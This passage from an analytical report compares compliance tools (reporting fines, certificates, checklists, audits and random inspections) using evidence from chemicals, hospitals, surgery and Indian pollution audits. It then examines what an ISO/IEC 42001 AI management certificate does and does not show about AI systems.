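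His model, set out in a 2006 draft, has a bank that watches a transaction and receives an imperfect signal of whether it is money laundering. The authorities see only whether the bank filed a report, not how suspicious it was. They fine the bank if they later prove laundering that it failed to report, but a needless report brings no penalty. If a share *α* of transactions is laundering and the signal is right with probability *δ*, then the chance that a transaction with a bad signal really is laundering is

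*αδ* / [*αδ* + (1 − *α*)(1 − *δ*)].

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 transactions are laundering and the bank's signal is right 90% of the time. It flags 90 of the laundering transactions and 90 of the 900 legal ones. If the bank reports only these 180, half of its reports are correct. Of the other 820 transactions, 10 are laundering, so each one the bank doesn't report still has about a 1.2% chance of being laundering. Once the fine is large enough, reporting all 1,000 is cheaper. The authorities then learn nothing from the reports, because they already knew that 10% of the transactions were laundering.

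Takáts concluded that governments should lower excessive fines and perhaps charge banks a fee for each report. He also argued, counterintuitively, that fines should fall as laundering becomes more harmful, because the authorities will then investigate more and banks will already face a greater risk of being caught. In the draft he noted that American fines and reports had both risen while prosecutions had fallen, with no sign of a drop in laundering. That pattern fits the model, but a change in prosecutors' priorities could also explain the fall in prosecutions.

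Evidence from Italy suggests the opposite. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compares banks' reporting before and after on-site inspections, using detailed data from the Bank of Italy and the country's anti-money-laundering authority.

Inspected banks then filed more reports than they otherwise would have, especially when the authorities intervened after the inspection. The increase was not limited to low-quality reports, contrary to the concern raised by the "crying wolf" argument.

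The two findings are compatible. In Takáts's model, the bank must also face some fines, because otherwise it would not monitor its transactions. The Italian banks may have been reporting too little before the inspectors came. For AI, it matters which mistakes a rule punishes. If a regulator fines companies only for failing to report AI incidents, they have good reason to report every odd chatbot answer, and the report of a dangerous failure may go unread among thousands of trivial ones.

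### An illustrative team with 40 hours a week

A calculation with invented numbers shows how added requirements could weaken a control even if nobody gets tired or careless. A team has 40 hours a week to review AI systems, and recording each review takes half an hour. Each serious system has one fault, and the chance of finding it after *t* hours of thought is 1 − *e*^(−*t*). Reviewers therefore find 63% of faults in the first hour and another 23% in the second.

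With 20 serious systems, recording takes 10 hours and leaves the team an hour and a half to think about each one. The team finds about 15.5 of the 20 faults. Then a new rule adds 30 minor systems, such as the tool that suggests meeting times. Recording now takes 25 hours, and if the team splits the remaining 15 hours evenly, each system gets 18 minutes. The team finds about 5.2 of the same 20 faults, but its records show 50 completed reviews instead of 20.

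The extra recording and the thinner attention each account for about half of the loss, so the team can attack either one:

| Arrangement | Hours of recording | Thought per serious system | Serious faults found, of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 serious systems only | 10 | 90 minutes | 15.5 |
| 30 minor systems added, time split evenly | 25 | 18 minutes | 5.2 |
| Same 50 systems, but thought goes only to the serious ones | 25 | 45 minutes | 10.6 |
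| Same, with a single one-hour record for all the minor systems | 11 | 87 minutes | 15.3 |
| 50 systems with shared records, time split evenly | 8.3 | 38 minutes | 9.4 |
| Shared records, and thought goes only to the serious systems | 8.3 | 95 minutes | 15.9 |

The rows with shared records assume that the half hour of recording consists of three ten-minute entries, one for each of three rules, and that all three regulators would accept the same entry. Shared records alone recover less than half of the loss. If the team also triages, sorting systems by risk and concentrating on the riskiest, it finds a slightly larger number of serious faults than it did before the new rule, and it also has a list of its minor systems.

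The result also depends on what the new rule adds. Suppose the extra systems were just as risky as the original 20, each with a fault of its own. The team would then find about 17 faults by reviewing 30 systems, more than the 15.5 it found with 20, because the first few minutes on a neglected system are more likely to reveal a fault than the last few on a familiar one. Beyond about 30 systems, each further review would lower the total. A requirement that draws the team's attention to a neglected danger can therefore justify somewhat less thorough reviews elsewhere.

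The example probably underestimates the value of paperwork, since it assumes that recording never finds a fault. A reviewer who has to write down a reason for approving a system may notice that there isn't a good one. The example also cuts the time for each review by 80%, while the food inspectors shortened their visits by only a few percent an hour, so their results aren't evidence that real teams suffer losses this large. To find out, someone would have to record how long reviewers spend on each AI system and how many known faults they catch, before and after a new rule.

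### Duties that share evidence or bring new staff

The case for overload depends heavily on the assumption that the team in the example has a fixed 40 hours a week. If the new rule persuaded the company to pay for 100, the team could give all 50 systems the original hour and a half and find as many serious faults as before. With triage, it would need only 55 hours. A company that reviewed nothing before the rule has no control to weaken, and even a clumsy requirement may be an improvement. Some of ONCD's respondents also saw value in regulation. The Aerospace Industries Association called it "appropriate and necessary" to establish minimum security and a level playing field, and asked for simpler rules and fewer repeated audits.

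However, new staff don't always do safety work. The financial council told ONCD that the largest firms employ many people solely to prepare for regulators' examinations and deal with the results. Smaller firms can seldom afford this, so the same people must handle both examinations and safety work. This fits the published version of Kalmenovitz and colleagues' study, which found that fragmented regulation makes small firms more likely to leave an industry. An AI start-up with one compliance officer is in a much weaker position than a large bank facing the same rules.

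Companies can reuse evidence across regulators only if the regulators accept it. ONCD distinguishes harmonization, in which regulators agree on common requirements, from reciprocity, in which one regulator accepts another's finding that a company has met them. Under reciprocity, a company that had proved its login security to one regulator would not have to prove it again to the next. Respondents could name few working examples. The closest was the Cyber Risk Institute Profile, which maps the financial sector's many rules onto one framework. The Credit Union National Association said the Profile frees "limited cyber staff" to work on newer technology such as generative AI.

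That account comes from a trade association that favors the tool, and companies have an interest in overstating both the burden of rules and the benefits of simplifying them. Regulators cannot easily check either claim, because the company keeps the timesheets and decides which tasks to call compliance. Even an honest estimate of the hours saved would not show whether the company had its reviewers spend longer on its most dangerous systems or simply employed fewer reviewers.

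## Have certificates, checklists and audits made other industries safer?

Researchers need records of harm, not timesheets, to tell whether a company's controls protect anyone. Some older industries keep them. American chemical plants report their toxic emissions to the government every year, hospitals record which patients died after surgery, and injured workers file insurance claims. Researchers have used this data to test voluntary codes, certificates, checklists, audits and inspections. Some clearly reduced harm, others made no visible difference, and one may have made pollution worse.

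In most of the studies, organizations chose whether to join a program or how seriously to take it, so members may have differed from non-members from the start. The most reliable results come from two cases, in India and California, where organizations were randomly selected for the new audits or inspections.

### A code of conduct without penalties

An accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984 and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. In 1989 the main American trade association responded with Responsible Care, a program that every member had to adopt. King and Lenox report in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that the program's codes listed more than 100 management practices but set no limits on pollution. Each company chose its own targets and assessed its own progress once a year. One of the association's board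 members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

King and Lenox asked whether members cleaned up faster than other chemical companies. They took emissions reports from 3,606 facilities for 1987 to 1996 and weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated what a plant of a given size in a given branch of the industry would normally emit, and scored each plant by the difference:

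relative emissions = actual emissions − expected emissions.

Dirtier companies were more likely to join the program, and members then improved their relative emissions more slowly than non-members. After 1990, non-members began improving faster, while members improved no faster than they had before the program existed. Emissions from the industry as a whole fell by nearly half over the period.

When King and Lenox compared each company only with itself over time, the difference between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant. This test removes lasting differences between companies, but it can estimate the effect of membership only from the few companies that joined or left after the program began. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, also criticized the data on changes in output. A plant whose output had fallen by 20% might record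 the ratio as 0.8, 8 or 80.

Their own method is to find something that pushes a company to join but does not otherwise affect the plant under study. If Dow Chemical must cut pollution at a plant in New Jersey because of local pressure, joining becomes cheaper for the whole company, including a plant in Louisiana that faces no such pressure. The researchers can then use the Louisiana plant's emissions to estimate the effect of membership. The method fails if Dow's engineers apply what they learn in New Jersey to the Louisiana plant, although the researchers tested for this.

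*Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013), the published version of the study, covers 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. It estimates that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%, which would cancel about four years of the industry's normal progress. The size of the effect is uncertain. In the draft, members' plants did no better on average than comparable plants, and only some versions of the analysis showed them doing worse, by 7% to 9%. Before adjustment, members even look better than other plants, since their air pollution per employee fell by 11.8% a year in the 1990s, compared with 2.6% for the others. The case against Responsible Care therefore depends on how researchers adjust for differences between the plants. Still, neither team found that the program made the average member cleaner.

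The findings on accidents are different. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) used similar data for the same years and estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a drop of 69%. A simpler method, which matched members with similar non-members, put the number prevented at 0.66 per 100 plants, which would be a drop of roughly 15% from the same starting rate. Both estimates suggest that the program reduced accidents, but they are too far apart to show by how much.

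The contrast may arise because an explosion damages the company's own plant, while routine emissions mostly harm other people. A manager who learns a safer way to store a chemical therefore has reason to use it even without a penalty. Neither study tested this explanation.

Companies could also benefit from self-regulation without becoming cleaner. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, Barnett and King found that an accident at one chemical company did less damage to others in the industry once a self-regulatory institution existed. Meyer and Rowan's theory of legitimacy would predict this, but outsiders may also have had good reason to worry less if accidents were becoming rarer.

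Responsible Care, which had let companies assess themselves, began to require certification by an independent third party in 2005. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* compares members' facilities with similar non-members' from 1995 to 2010 and finds no statistically significant effect on accidents. Accidents at chemical plants are rare, so the study could have missed a modest benefit, though it was less likely to miss a large one. In preliminary results, Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) found that certification lowered members' emissions relative to other plants' but did not change how fast those emissions were falling.

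### What an environmental certificate tells a customer

ISO 14001 is the environmental counterpart of ISO/IEC 42001. As a management system standard, it leaves the level of pollution to the facility and the law. *Covenants with weak swords* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) describes its monitoring and sanctions as weak, but reports that among more than 3,000 American facilities regulated as major sources of air pollution, certified ones reduced their emissions more than uncertified ones. In another article on nearly 3,700 facilities, Potoski and Prakash (2005) found that certified facilities also complied with air pollution law better than they would have without certification.

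The main doubt about both results is whether the certificate caused the improvement. The analysis allowed for facilities' past records and tried to correct for their choice to join, but a manager who wants to run a cleaner plant may both seek a certificate and cut emissions. Legal compliance is also an easier test than cutting pollution, because a plant can meet its permit every year without becoming cleaner.

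Aravind and Christmann (2011), in *Decoupling of Standard Implementation from Certification*, examined how well certified facilities had implemented the standard. As a group, certified facilities performed no differently from uncertified ones. Although they all held the same certificate, those that had implemented the standard well performed better than uncertified facilities, while those that had implemented it badly did not.

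An average can easily hide such a split. Suppose, for illustration, that 30% of certified plants follow the standard closely and pollute 20% less as a result, while the other 70% change nothing. Certified plants would then pollute only 6% less overall, which a study could easily miss among the ordinary differences between plants. A customer who relies on the certificate would have a 70% chance of choosing a plant that changed nothing.

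This could explain why Potoski and Prakash saw an average benefit and Aravind and Christmann did not, if the two samples contained different shares of careful plants. It does not prove that careful implementation reduces pollution, because well-run plants may be better at both implementing the standard and limiting pollution. Firm size may also matter. *The ISO 14001 Standard and Firms' Environmental Performance* (Nemati, Zheng and Hu, 2019), a study of American makers of transport equipment, concluded that encouraging certification might reduce toxic releases from large firms.

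### Hospitals that bought security and still lost data

Computer security may be the closest of these comparisons for AI, because attackers keep adapting and a purchased tool protects little if staff work around it. In *When Do IT Security Investments Matter?*, Angst, Block and colleagues (2017) followed more than 5,000 American hospitals from 2005 to 2013, a period with 938 recorded data breaches. They measured investment by counting each hospital's security technologies, such as encryption, firewalls and fingerprint scanners. They expected hospitals with more of these technologies to have fewer breaches, but found that they had more.

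Their explanation is that some hospitals adopted technology symbolically, while others adopted it substantively and built it into daily work. No database records which hospitals did which, so the researchers used a statistical method that assumes two hidden groups and sorts hospitals by how their risk of a breach changed over time. They then compared the groups with the predictions of sociological theory, most of which held. The hospitals they labeled symbolic tended to be older, smaller, for-profit or religious, and to belong to smaller hospital chains. The researchers had also expected teaching hospitals to adopt technology symbolically, but found the reverse.

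In the symbolic group, more security technology was associated with a breach risk that kept rising. In the substantive group, the risk rose at first and leveled off after 2006, but did not fall. By 2013, the predicted chance of a breach was 38 percentage points higher in the symbolic group. Only about 2% of all hospitals had a recorded breach that year, so the symbolic group, with its high predicted risk, must have been small.

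The study is weaker evidence about box-ticking than it looks. Angst and colleagues sorted the hospitals by their breaches, so one group unsurprisingly had more of them. They support calling that group "symbolic" with the hospitals' other characteristics, many of which have a simpler explanation. A small, old hospital may have outdated computers and little money, and its staff may be doing their best with both. The data also cover only the breaches that somebody discovered and reported. Hospitals with better tools may notice more break-ins, which would make security spending look harmful. Angst and colleagues also suggest that hackers may be drawn to hospitals that advertise advanced security. Despite these doubts, the study still supports the finding that the number of installed tools was a poor guide to how safe a hospital's data were.

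### One surgical checklist, two results

A checklist is the most literal kind of checkbox exercise, and surgery's use of one is among the most celebrated successes. In "A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population" (2009), Alex Haynes, Atul Gawande and colleagues introduced a 19-item list at eight hospitals in eight cities, from Seattle to Ifakara in Tanzania. Staff stopped before anesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient left the operating room, and confirmed details such as the patient's identity, the site of the operation and whether antibiotics had been given on time.

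After the hospitals introduced the checklist, deaths fell from 1.5% of 3,733 patients (about 56) to 0.8% of 3,955 (about 32), and major complications fell from 11% to 7%. The hospitals had volunteered, local leaders trained the staff, and observers recorded what happened. The study had no comparison hospitals, so some of the improvement could have come from the attention or from other changes made at the same time.

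A much larger test came in Ontario, where hospitals had to start reporting publicly how often they used a surgical checklist. Nearly all reported using it in almost every operation. In "Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada" (2014), David Urbach and colleagues compared more than 200,000 procedures at 101 hospitals in the three months before and after each hospital adopted a checklist. The risk of death went from 0.71% to 0.65%, a difference that chance could explain, and complications barely changed.

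The patient-safety researcher Lucian Leape argued in an accompanying editorial, "The Checklist Conundrum", that the most likely reason was that surgical teams had not really used the list. Hospitals reported their own compliance and had reason to report a high figure. A nurse can tick all the items alone while the surgeon is already at work, and the record will look the same as if the team had stopped to talk. On this view, Ontario's problem was policy-practice decoupling, which the province's reporting rule may have encouraged.

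The rival explanation is that the teams did use the checklist, but it had little left to improve. Ontario's hospitals started with a death rate less than half that of the eight hospitals, partly because they treated different patients, and many of their teams probably already confirmed the patient's identity and gave antibiotics. This explanation would be closer to means-ends decoupling. The study had no independent observations of what happened in the operating rooms, so its data can't show which explanation is right. It also didn't rule out a modest benefit, since the plausible results ranged from 20% lower odds of death to 3% higher. Even a 20% reduction is well short of the near-halving that Haynes and colleagues saw.

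### Changing who pays the auditor

When organizations cannot be trusted to report on themselves, an outside auditor usually checks them, but the organizations commonly choose and pay that auditor. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat that shows how much damage this arrangement can do, and that it can be repaired.

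Since 1996, Gujarat had required certain highly polluting plants to hire a private auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollution and reported to the state's regulator. Auditors needed technical qualifications and recertification every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their license for a false report. But plants shopped around for auditors and paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while an honest audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000. At that price, auditors were presumably skipping measurements and making up readings, much as former customers accuse Delve of inventing evidence. The regulator thought the reports too unreliable to act on and reviewed them mostly as a formality.

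The economists worked with the regulator to change the system for a randomly chosen half of the 473 eligible plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. For two years these plants had to accept an auditor assigned by lottery. The auditor's fee came from a central fund and was fixed at 45,000 rupees, enough to pay for the measurements and leave a modest profit. Engineers from independent colleges rechecked a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within two weeks, by measuring the same pollutants at the same points.

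In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy. For each pollutant, the researchers calculated

(auditor's reading − engineers' reading) / standard deviation of the engineers' readings,

and averaged the results. A score of zero meant a perfect match, and a negative score meant that the auditor had made the plant look cleaner than it was. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average fee at 45,000.

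Near the end of the experiment, the engineers also rechecked some plants under the old system without telling the plants' auditors. Under that system, 29% of audit readings falsely showed a plant within the legal limit, and many of the invented figures were just below it, where they would attract little attention. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report a false pass. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once were more truthful under the new one, so the improvement came from the incentives and did not depend on finding more honest auditors.

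About six months after the last audits, an independent survey found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants with reformed audits, and that the dirtiest plants had cut the most. The regulator now had reports it could trust, and these plants had the most to lose because it reserved its harshest penalties, such as closing a plant or cutting off its electricity, for those far above the limit.

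Because the reforms were introduced together, the experiment cannot show which of them mattered most. Duflo and colleagues argue that each one depends on the others. An auditor could accept a higher fee and still take a bribe if nobody checked the readings, and with spot checks alone, lenient auditors would still get the most repeat business. The experiment lasted two years in one state, and around 30% of plants in both groups submitted no audit in a given year. Random assignment still makes it much stronger evidence than the studies of certificates, and it measured the effect on pollution as well as on auditors' reports.

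### Inspections assigned by lottery

Government inspectors aren't paid by the companies they inspect, but their effect on safety is hard to measure because they usually go where something has already gone wrong. Inspected workplaces may therefore look more dangerous than others, and their injury rates may fall the next year simply because the previous year was unusually bad.

California's workplace safety agency, however, chose some of its inspections in hazardous industries at random. In "Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss" (2012), David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson compared 409 randomly chosen workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. Inspected workplaces later had 9.4% fewer injuries and 26% lower injury costs. The researchers found no sign that the inspections reduced jobs or sales, or drove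 companies out of business.

The study measured injuries by workers' compensation claims, so an employer that discouraged claims after an inspection would have looked safer than it was. The result also comes from one state's more dangerous industries, where an inspector can see a missing guard on a saw and order the company to fit one. Within those limits, it is strong evidence against the view that inspections only produce paperwork. Evidently, either inspectors catch enough hazards to reduce injuries even though they tire over a long day, or employers fix hazards because they expect to be caught.

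### What separated the programs that worked

The clearest differences lie in who did the checking and what a bad result could cost:

| Program | Who checked | Cost of a bad result | Effect on harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care before outside certification | The company itself | Pressure from other members | Fewer accidents; pollution no better, and possibly worse |
| ISO 14001 | An outside certifier, normally paid by the facility | Loss of the certificate | Lower emissions in one large study; a benefit only for careful adopters in another |
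| Surgical checklist, eight hospitals | Observers working with the researchers | None | Large drop in deaths and complications |
| Surgical checklist, Ontario | The hospital itself | A poor public compliance figure | No clear change |
| Gujarat's reformed audits | An assigned auditor whose readings others rechecked | Lower pay for the auditor; possible fines or closure for the plant | Lower pollution |
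| California's random inspections | A government inspector | Fines and orders to fix hazards | Fewer injuries |

Penalties only partly explain the results. The eight hospitals faced none, and Responsible Care seems to have reduced accidents without them. In both cases, the people doing the work had their own reasons to prevent harm, since surgeons want their patients to survive and companies don't want to lose plants. Penalties seem to matter more where the harm falls on outsiders, as with pollution.

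An outside check is not enough by itself either. Outside certification made no measurable difference to accidents under Responsible Care. Gujarat's old system had independent firms, qualified staff and compulsory rotation, but its auditors still falsified readings on a large scale. Nobody checked the auditors, and the regulator was unwilling to act on their reports. The reform introduced checks on the auditors, which encouraged the regulator to act.

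King and Lenox drew a similar lesson from the American nuclear industry, whose self-regulation the political scientist Joseph Rees judged highly successful. The industry's own body could pass its findings to the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Rees called the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". It did so twice, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King later named outside pressure and impartial checks as features of effective programs. The nuclear industry is a single case, with few companies and little competition on price, so the success of its self-regulation may have had other causes.

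### Which of these conditions hold for AI?

The Gujarat reforms would be easiest to copy for AI systems that make many similar decisions, such as tools that rank job applicants or set loan terms. A regulator could assign the auditor, pay the fee from a common fund and have a second team recalculate some of the results. Repeating a test would be easier than it is with pollution, because a factory's emissions change from day to day, while a company can store an exact version of its model so that a second auditor can run the same test on the same data. The company would have to keep the version it actually used, because otherwise it could submit a more cautious one for testing, just as a factory can switch on its filters when it knows an auditor is coming.

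Spot checks work less well where experts have not agreed on how to measure the danger. Gujarat's auditors and the engineers who rechecked their readings used the same equipment and procedures, so a large gap between the two sets of readings pointed to carelessness or fraud. Two honest teams testing whether a chatbot would help someone make a biological weapon may disagree because one thought of better questions. If their pay depended on agreement, both would have a reason to stick to the same easy questions. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical alternative, in which whoever hires the inspector secretly changes something and sees whether the inspector reports it. For AI, a regulator could give auditors a model with a known hidden flaw and pay them based on whether they find it.

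The hardest condition to meet is frequent accidents. Researchers could measure Responsible Care's effect because they had thousands of plants and accidents to study every year. Suppose each of twelve leading AI developers had a 1% chance of causing a disaster in any year, and a new safety rule cut this to 0.5%. Over ten years, the chance of seeing no disaster would be about 30% without the rule and 55% with it. Seeing no disasters, or just one, would therefore be weak evidence of whether the rule worked. Random inspections would not solve this problem with only twelve companies, although they could work well for the many thousands of employers that use AI in hiring.

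Researchers could instead count smaller and more common failures, such as leaks of private data or harmful answers from chatbots. These are worth reducing for their own sake, but counting them may reveal little about catastrophic risk. If the estimates for Responsible Care are right, companies in the program had fewer accidents but no less pollution, so anyone who judged it by accidents alone would have been badly wrong about pollution.

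The contrast between accidents and emissions also suggests where voluntary AI controls are most likely to work. A chatbot that leaks customers' secrets embarrasses the company that runs it, so the company has a reason to prevent leaks whatever the rules require. But when a biased hiring tool rejects an applicant, the applicant usually never learns why, and the employer may never notice the loss. The employer therefore has much less reason to look for the fault unless an outsider can find it and penalize the employer for it.

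## What does an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate show about an AI system?

A company can hire an outside certifier to audit its AI management against ISO/IEC 42001. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC published this management system standard in December 2023. A certificate means the auditors found a working process for handling AI risks in a stated part of the organization. It doesn't mean any AI system passed a test, because the standard sets no threshold for how a model must behave.

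### From scope to surveillance

A software company might sell a customer-service chatbot and use another tool to rank its job applicants. To apply the standard, it first writes down the scope of its management system, meaning the products, teams and activities the standard will cover. It may include the chatbot and leave out the ranking tool. Senior managers then approve an AI policy, provide staff and money, and assign responsibilities.

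The company then assesses risk by listing what could go wrong with the chatbot, judging how likely and how serious each problem is, and deciding which ones to act on. The standard also requires an assessment of the chatbot's impact on individuals, groups and society. The results can differ. For example, a chatbot that talks customers out of valid refund claims may pose little risk to the company's finances while costing thousands of people money.

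The company then selects its controls. An annex to the standard lists 38, including testing a system before release, monitoring it in use, giving staff a way to report concerns, and checking suppliers. The company compares its choices with this list and records in a statement of applicability which controls it uses, which it leaves out, and why. Once the controls are running, internal auditors check them at planned intervals, senior managers review the findings, and the company corrects what has gone wrong.

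The outside audit begins only then. NSAI, Ireland's national standards authority, which also sells certification, describes two stages. In Stage 1 the auditors review the documents, the scope, management's commitment and the design of the controls. In Stage 2 they examine whether the company has put the management system into practice and whether it is effective. The American audit regulator similarly distinguishes between a control's design and its operation. After certification the auditors return for surveillance audits, typically once a year, and the company must renew its certification every three years. Getting the first certificate takes six to twelve months in all, according to Explore Agentic, an online guide that gives no data for the estimate.

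Auditors cannot read everything, so they take samples. Suppose a large company has 200 AI systems and has botched the impact assessments for 10 of them. An auditor who reads 10 assessments chosen at random will miss all the bad ones with probability

(190/200) × (189/199) × … × (181/191) ≈ 0.59.

Two later yearly visits, each with a fresh sample of the same size, would cut the chance of missing them every time to about 21%. A sensible auditor would also do better than chance by choosing the riskiest systems first, provided the company has listed them. But the calculation assumes the auditor recognizes a bad assessment on reading it, which is harder when the standard doesn't say what a good result is.

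### No pass mark for the model

Two employers might use AI to select candidates for interviews. One requires its tool to select women at no less than 95% of the rate for men. The other accepts 81%, just above the American rule of thumb of 80%. With 1,000 applicants of each sex and half of the men selected, the first tool must pick at least 475 women and the second only 405. Both employers can be certified if they set their criteria deliberately, considered the law and the people affected, and followed their own procedures. An auditor may ask the second employer to justify its figure, but the standard sets no minimum to compare it with. It also sets no limit on how much help a chatbot may give with a biological weapon.

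According to *Your AI Governance Certification Doesn’t Mean Your AI Is Safe* (dataaicontinuum, 2026), the standard also doesn't prescribe a method for assessing risks, so a company could rate them red, amber or green on a spreadsheet and still pass. The essay describes an Australian bank that adopted the standard and was later certified. About six months after the bank adopted it, an AI system in its collections department kept contacting a customer who had disclosed a mental health problem, and the system had no way to alert a supervisor to the disclosure. Nobody could tell from the bank's log how the system had reached its decisions. The essay doesn't identify the bank, and its author is promoting his own framework, which builds on the standard, so the story is at best an illustration.

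In another of his examples, a director asked what would stop her company from deploying ten autonomous systems in a year that each followed the rules but together held more authority than the board had agreed to hand over. The company had no answer. A company can choose to include a limit on the total authority it delegates to AI systems in its management system, but an auditor would have trouble insisting on one.

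There are good reasons for leaving numerical thresholds out of the standard. ISO and IEC wrote it for hospitals, banks and chatbot makers alike, and no single error rate would suit all of them. A threshold for model behavior would also go out of date quickly, and Wijen's work on sustainability standards suggests that uniform rules can do harm where causes are complicated. But without thresholds, the certificate protects mainly against policy-practice decoupling, in which a company doesn't follow its own policies. A company that faithfully follows a poor method would probably still pass the audit.

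### Reading one certificate

The scope statement is the most informative part of a certificate, though few customers are likely to read it. ServiceNow, an American company that sells software for running office work, prints its own in a footnote to its announcement. The statement is one long sentence, and each part of it limits what the certificate covers:

| What the statement covers | What it leaves open |
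|---|---|
| The management system that supports "ServiceNow AI" | Whether any particular agent gives correct or safe results |
| Agents, tools and utilities across the company's platform | Which versions the auditors looked at, if any |
| Features built on ServiceNow's own models and on other companies' | How those other companies trained and tested their models |
| ServiceNow's roles as an AI producer and AI provider | AI that ServiceNow only uses, for example to hire its own staff |
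| The controls in version 1.0 of its statement of applicability, dated August 22, 2025 | Which controls those are, unless the reader obtains the document |

The certificate doesn't report any test of ServiceNow's agents, and the auditors could have issued it without running an agent themselves. ServiceNow may well test its agents thoroughly, and the auditors may have read the results. The scope also names a family of products rather than a list of versions, so an agent released a month after the audit would seem to fall within it, although no auditor could have seen that agent before the next visit.

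A customer could close some of these gaps by asking for the statement of applicability and the latest test results on the agent it plans to buy. That takes more work than filing the certificate, and customers ask for certificates in large part to avoid such work.

### Who is certified

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, was among the first frontier AI companies to be certified. It announced the certificate in January 2025 and named Schellman as the certifier (Anthropic, 2025). Anthropic described the certificate as independent validation of a comprehensive framework for managing risk, and listed "rigorous testing and monitoring" among the framework's key elements. A certifier attests that the company has a process for testing, within the certificate's scope. The certificate does not show that Schellman tested Claude, though a reader could easily conclude that from the announcement.

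Anthropic's help pages list the certificate in an article about commercial products, such as Claude for Work and its programming interface, and send readers to a separate article for the free and paid consumer versions. A customer would need the certificate itself to know which products it covers, because a list of credentials does not define its scope. Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) still publicly listed the certificate at the start of December 2026, in an entry created or renewed in October 2025.

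Most of the interest in certification seems to come from companies that sell software to other businesses. BSI's *ISO/IEC 42001*, a sales page from the British certifier, names the online whiteboard company Miro as an early holder and says that more than 100 organizations are "working with BSI to gain" certification. Anaplan, which sells planning software, tells customers that any vendor can claim to be accountable but that the standard certifies a system that "actually proves those commitments". That claim is reasonable if the commitment is to follow a certain process, but too strong if the customer takes the commitment to be about how the AI behaves.

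### A framework without a certificate, and standards with legal force

The closest American equivalent is the AI Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in January 2023. It divides risk management into four functions called govern, map, measure and manage. A hospital applying it to a diagnostic tool would decide who is responsible, describe where and on whom it will use the tool, measure the tool's errors, and act on the results. Use of the framework is voluntary, and NIST doesn't certify anyone.

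Explore Agentic's guide describes ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST framework as different layers. ISO/IEC 42001 supplies the structure that an auditor samples, and the NIST framework guides the risk work on each use of AI. NIST publishes a table that matches one to the other, and the guide estimates that combining them takes about two days once a company has settled its scope. If that's right, using both adds little paperwork, but matching their headings doesn't measure an AI system's errors. The NIST framework doesn't set a pass mark either, because it leaves each organization to decide how much risk to tolerate.

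No auditor checks whether a company follows NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, so a company can claim to follow it after doing very little. But the company also has no reason to choose a narrow scope or tidy its records for an audit. A company that wants to understand its own risks may therefore get as much from the free framework as from a certificate, although its customers learn less. The framework is also open to political revision. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan called for NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from it.

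European harmonized standards have a legal effect that neither of the others has. Under Article 40 of the AI Act, a high-risk system that complies with such a standard has a presumption of conformity, meaning authorities presume it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. This applies only once the EU has published a reference to the standard in its Official Journal, and authorities can still rebut the presumption with evidence. Edelman found that American judges gradually came to treat employers' policies as signs of compliance, whereas the European system settles in advance which standards will count, so much depends on how demanding those standards are.

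ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't give this presumption. The Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to run a quality management system aimed at meeting the Act's requirements, which protect people's health, safety and fundamental rights, but ISO/IEC 42001 lets an organization work toward objectives it has largely set for itself. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC therefore began writing a separate standard, prEN 18286, and released a draft for public comment in October 2025. Related drafts cover risk management, data quality, bias and other subjects.

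Work on harmonized standards for the AI Act ran well behind schedule. The Official Journal had listed none by the end of 2025, and in November of that year the European Commission had proposed postponing the duties for high-risk systems, partly because the standards were late. A company with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate may already have many of the records that the European standards will require, but the certificate does not prove compliance with the Act.

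### Who checks the certifiers?

Any firm can issue a certificate, so buyers rely on accreditation bodies, which examine certifiers and recognize those they consider competent and impartial. The certifier BSI holds accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 from British, Dutch and American bodies. The American body, the ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB), also accredited Schellman.

For the first year and a half, certifiers had no published international standard specific to AI audits. ISO/IEC 42006 became the first in July 2025, six months after Anthropic announced its certificate. According to ISO (2025), it adds to the general rules for certifiers because auditors need special knowledge to assess the problems of ethics, data quality and transparency that AI raises.

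Much of the opening part of the final draft (ISO, 2025) covers conflicts of interest. Certifiers may not advise their ISO/IEC 42001 clients on risk management or on management systems for AI, information security or data protection. They also may not carry out a client's internal audits, even under another name such as "inspection". They may teach public courses if they stick to generic information, and may check beforehand whether a client is ready. During an audit, they may point out possible improvements but may not recommend a specific solution.

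These limits are sensible, although the services can be hard to separate in practice. BSI sells training, a pre-certification assessment and certification for the same standard, and presents each as having a distinct purpose. A readiness assessment shows a client where it falls short, and the client can usually work out the remedy from that.

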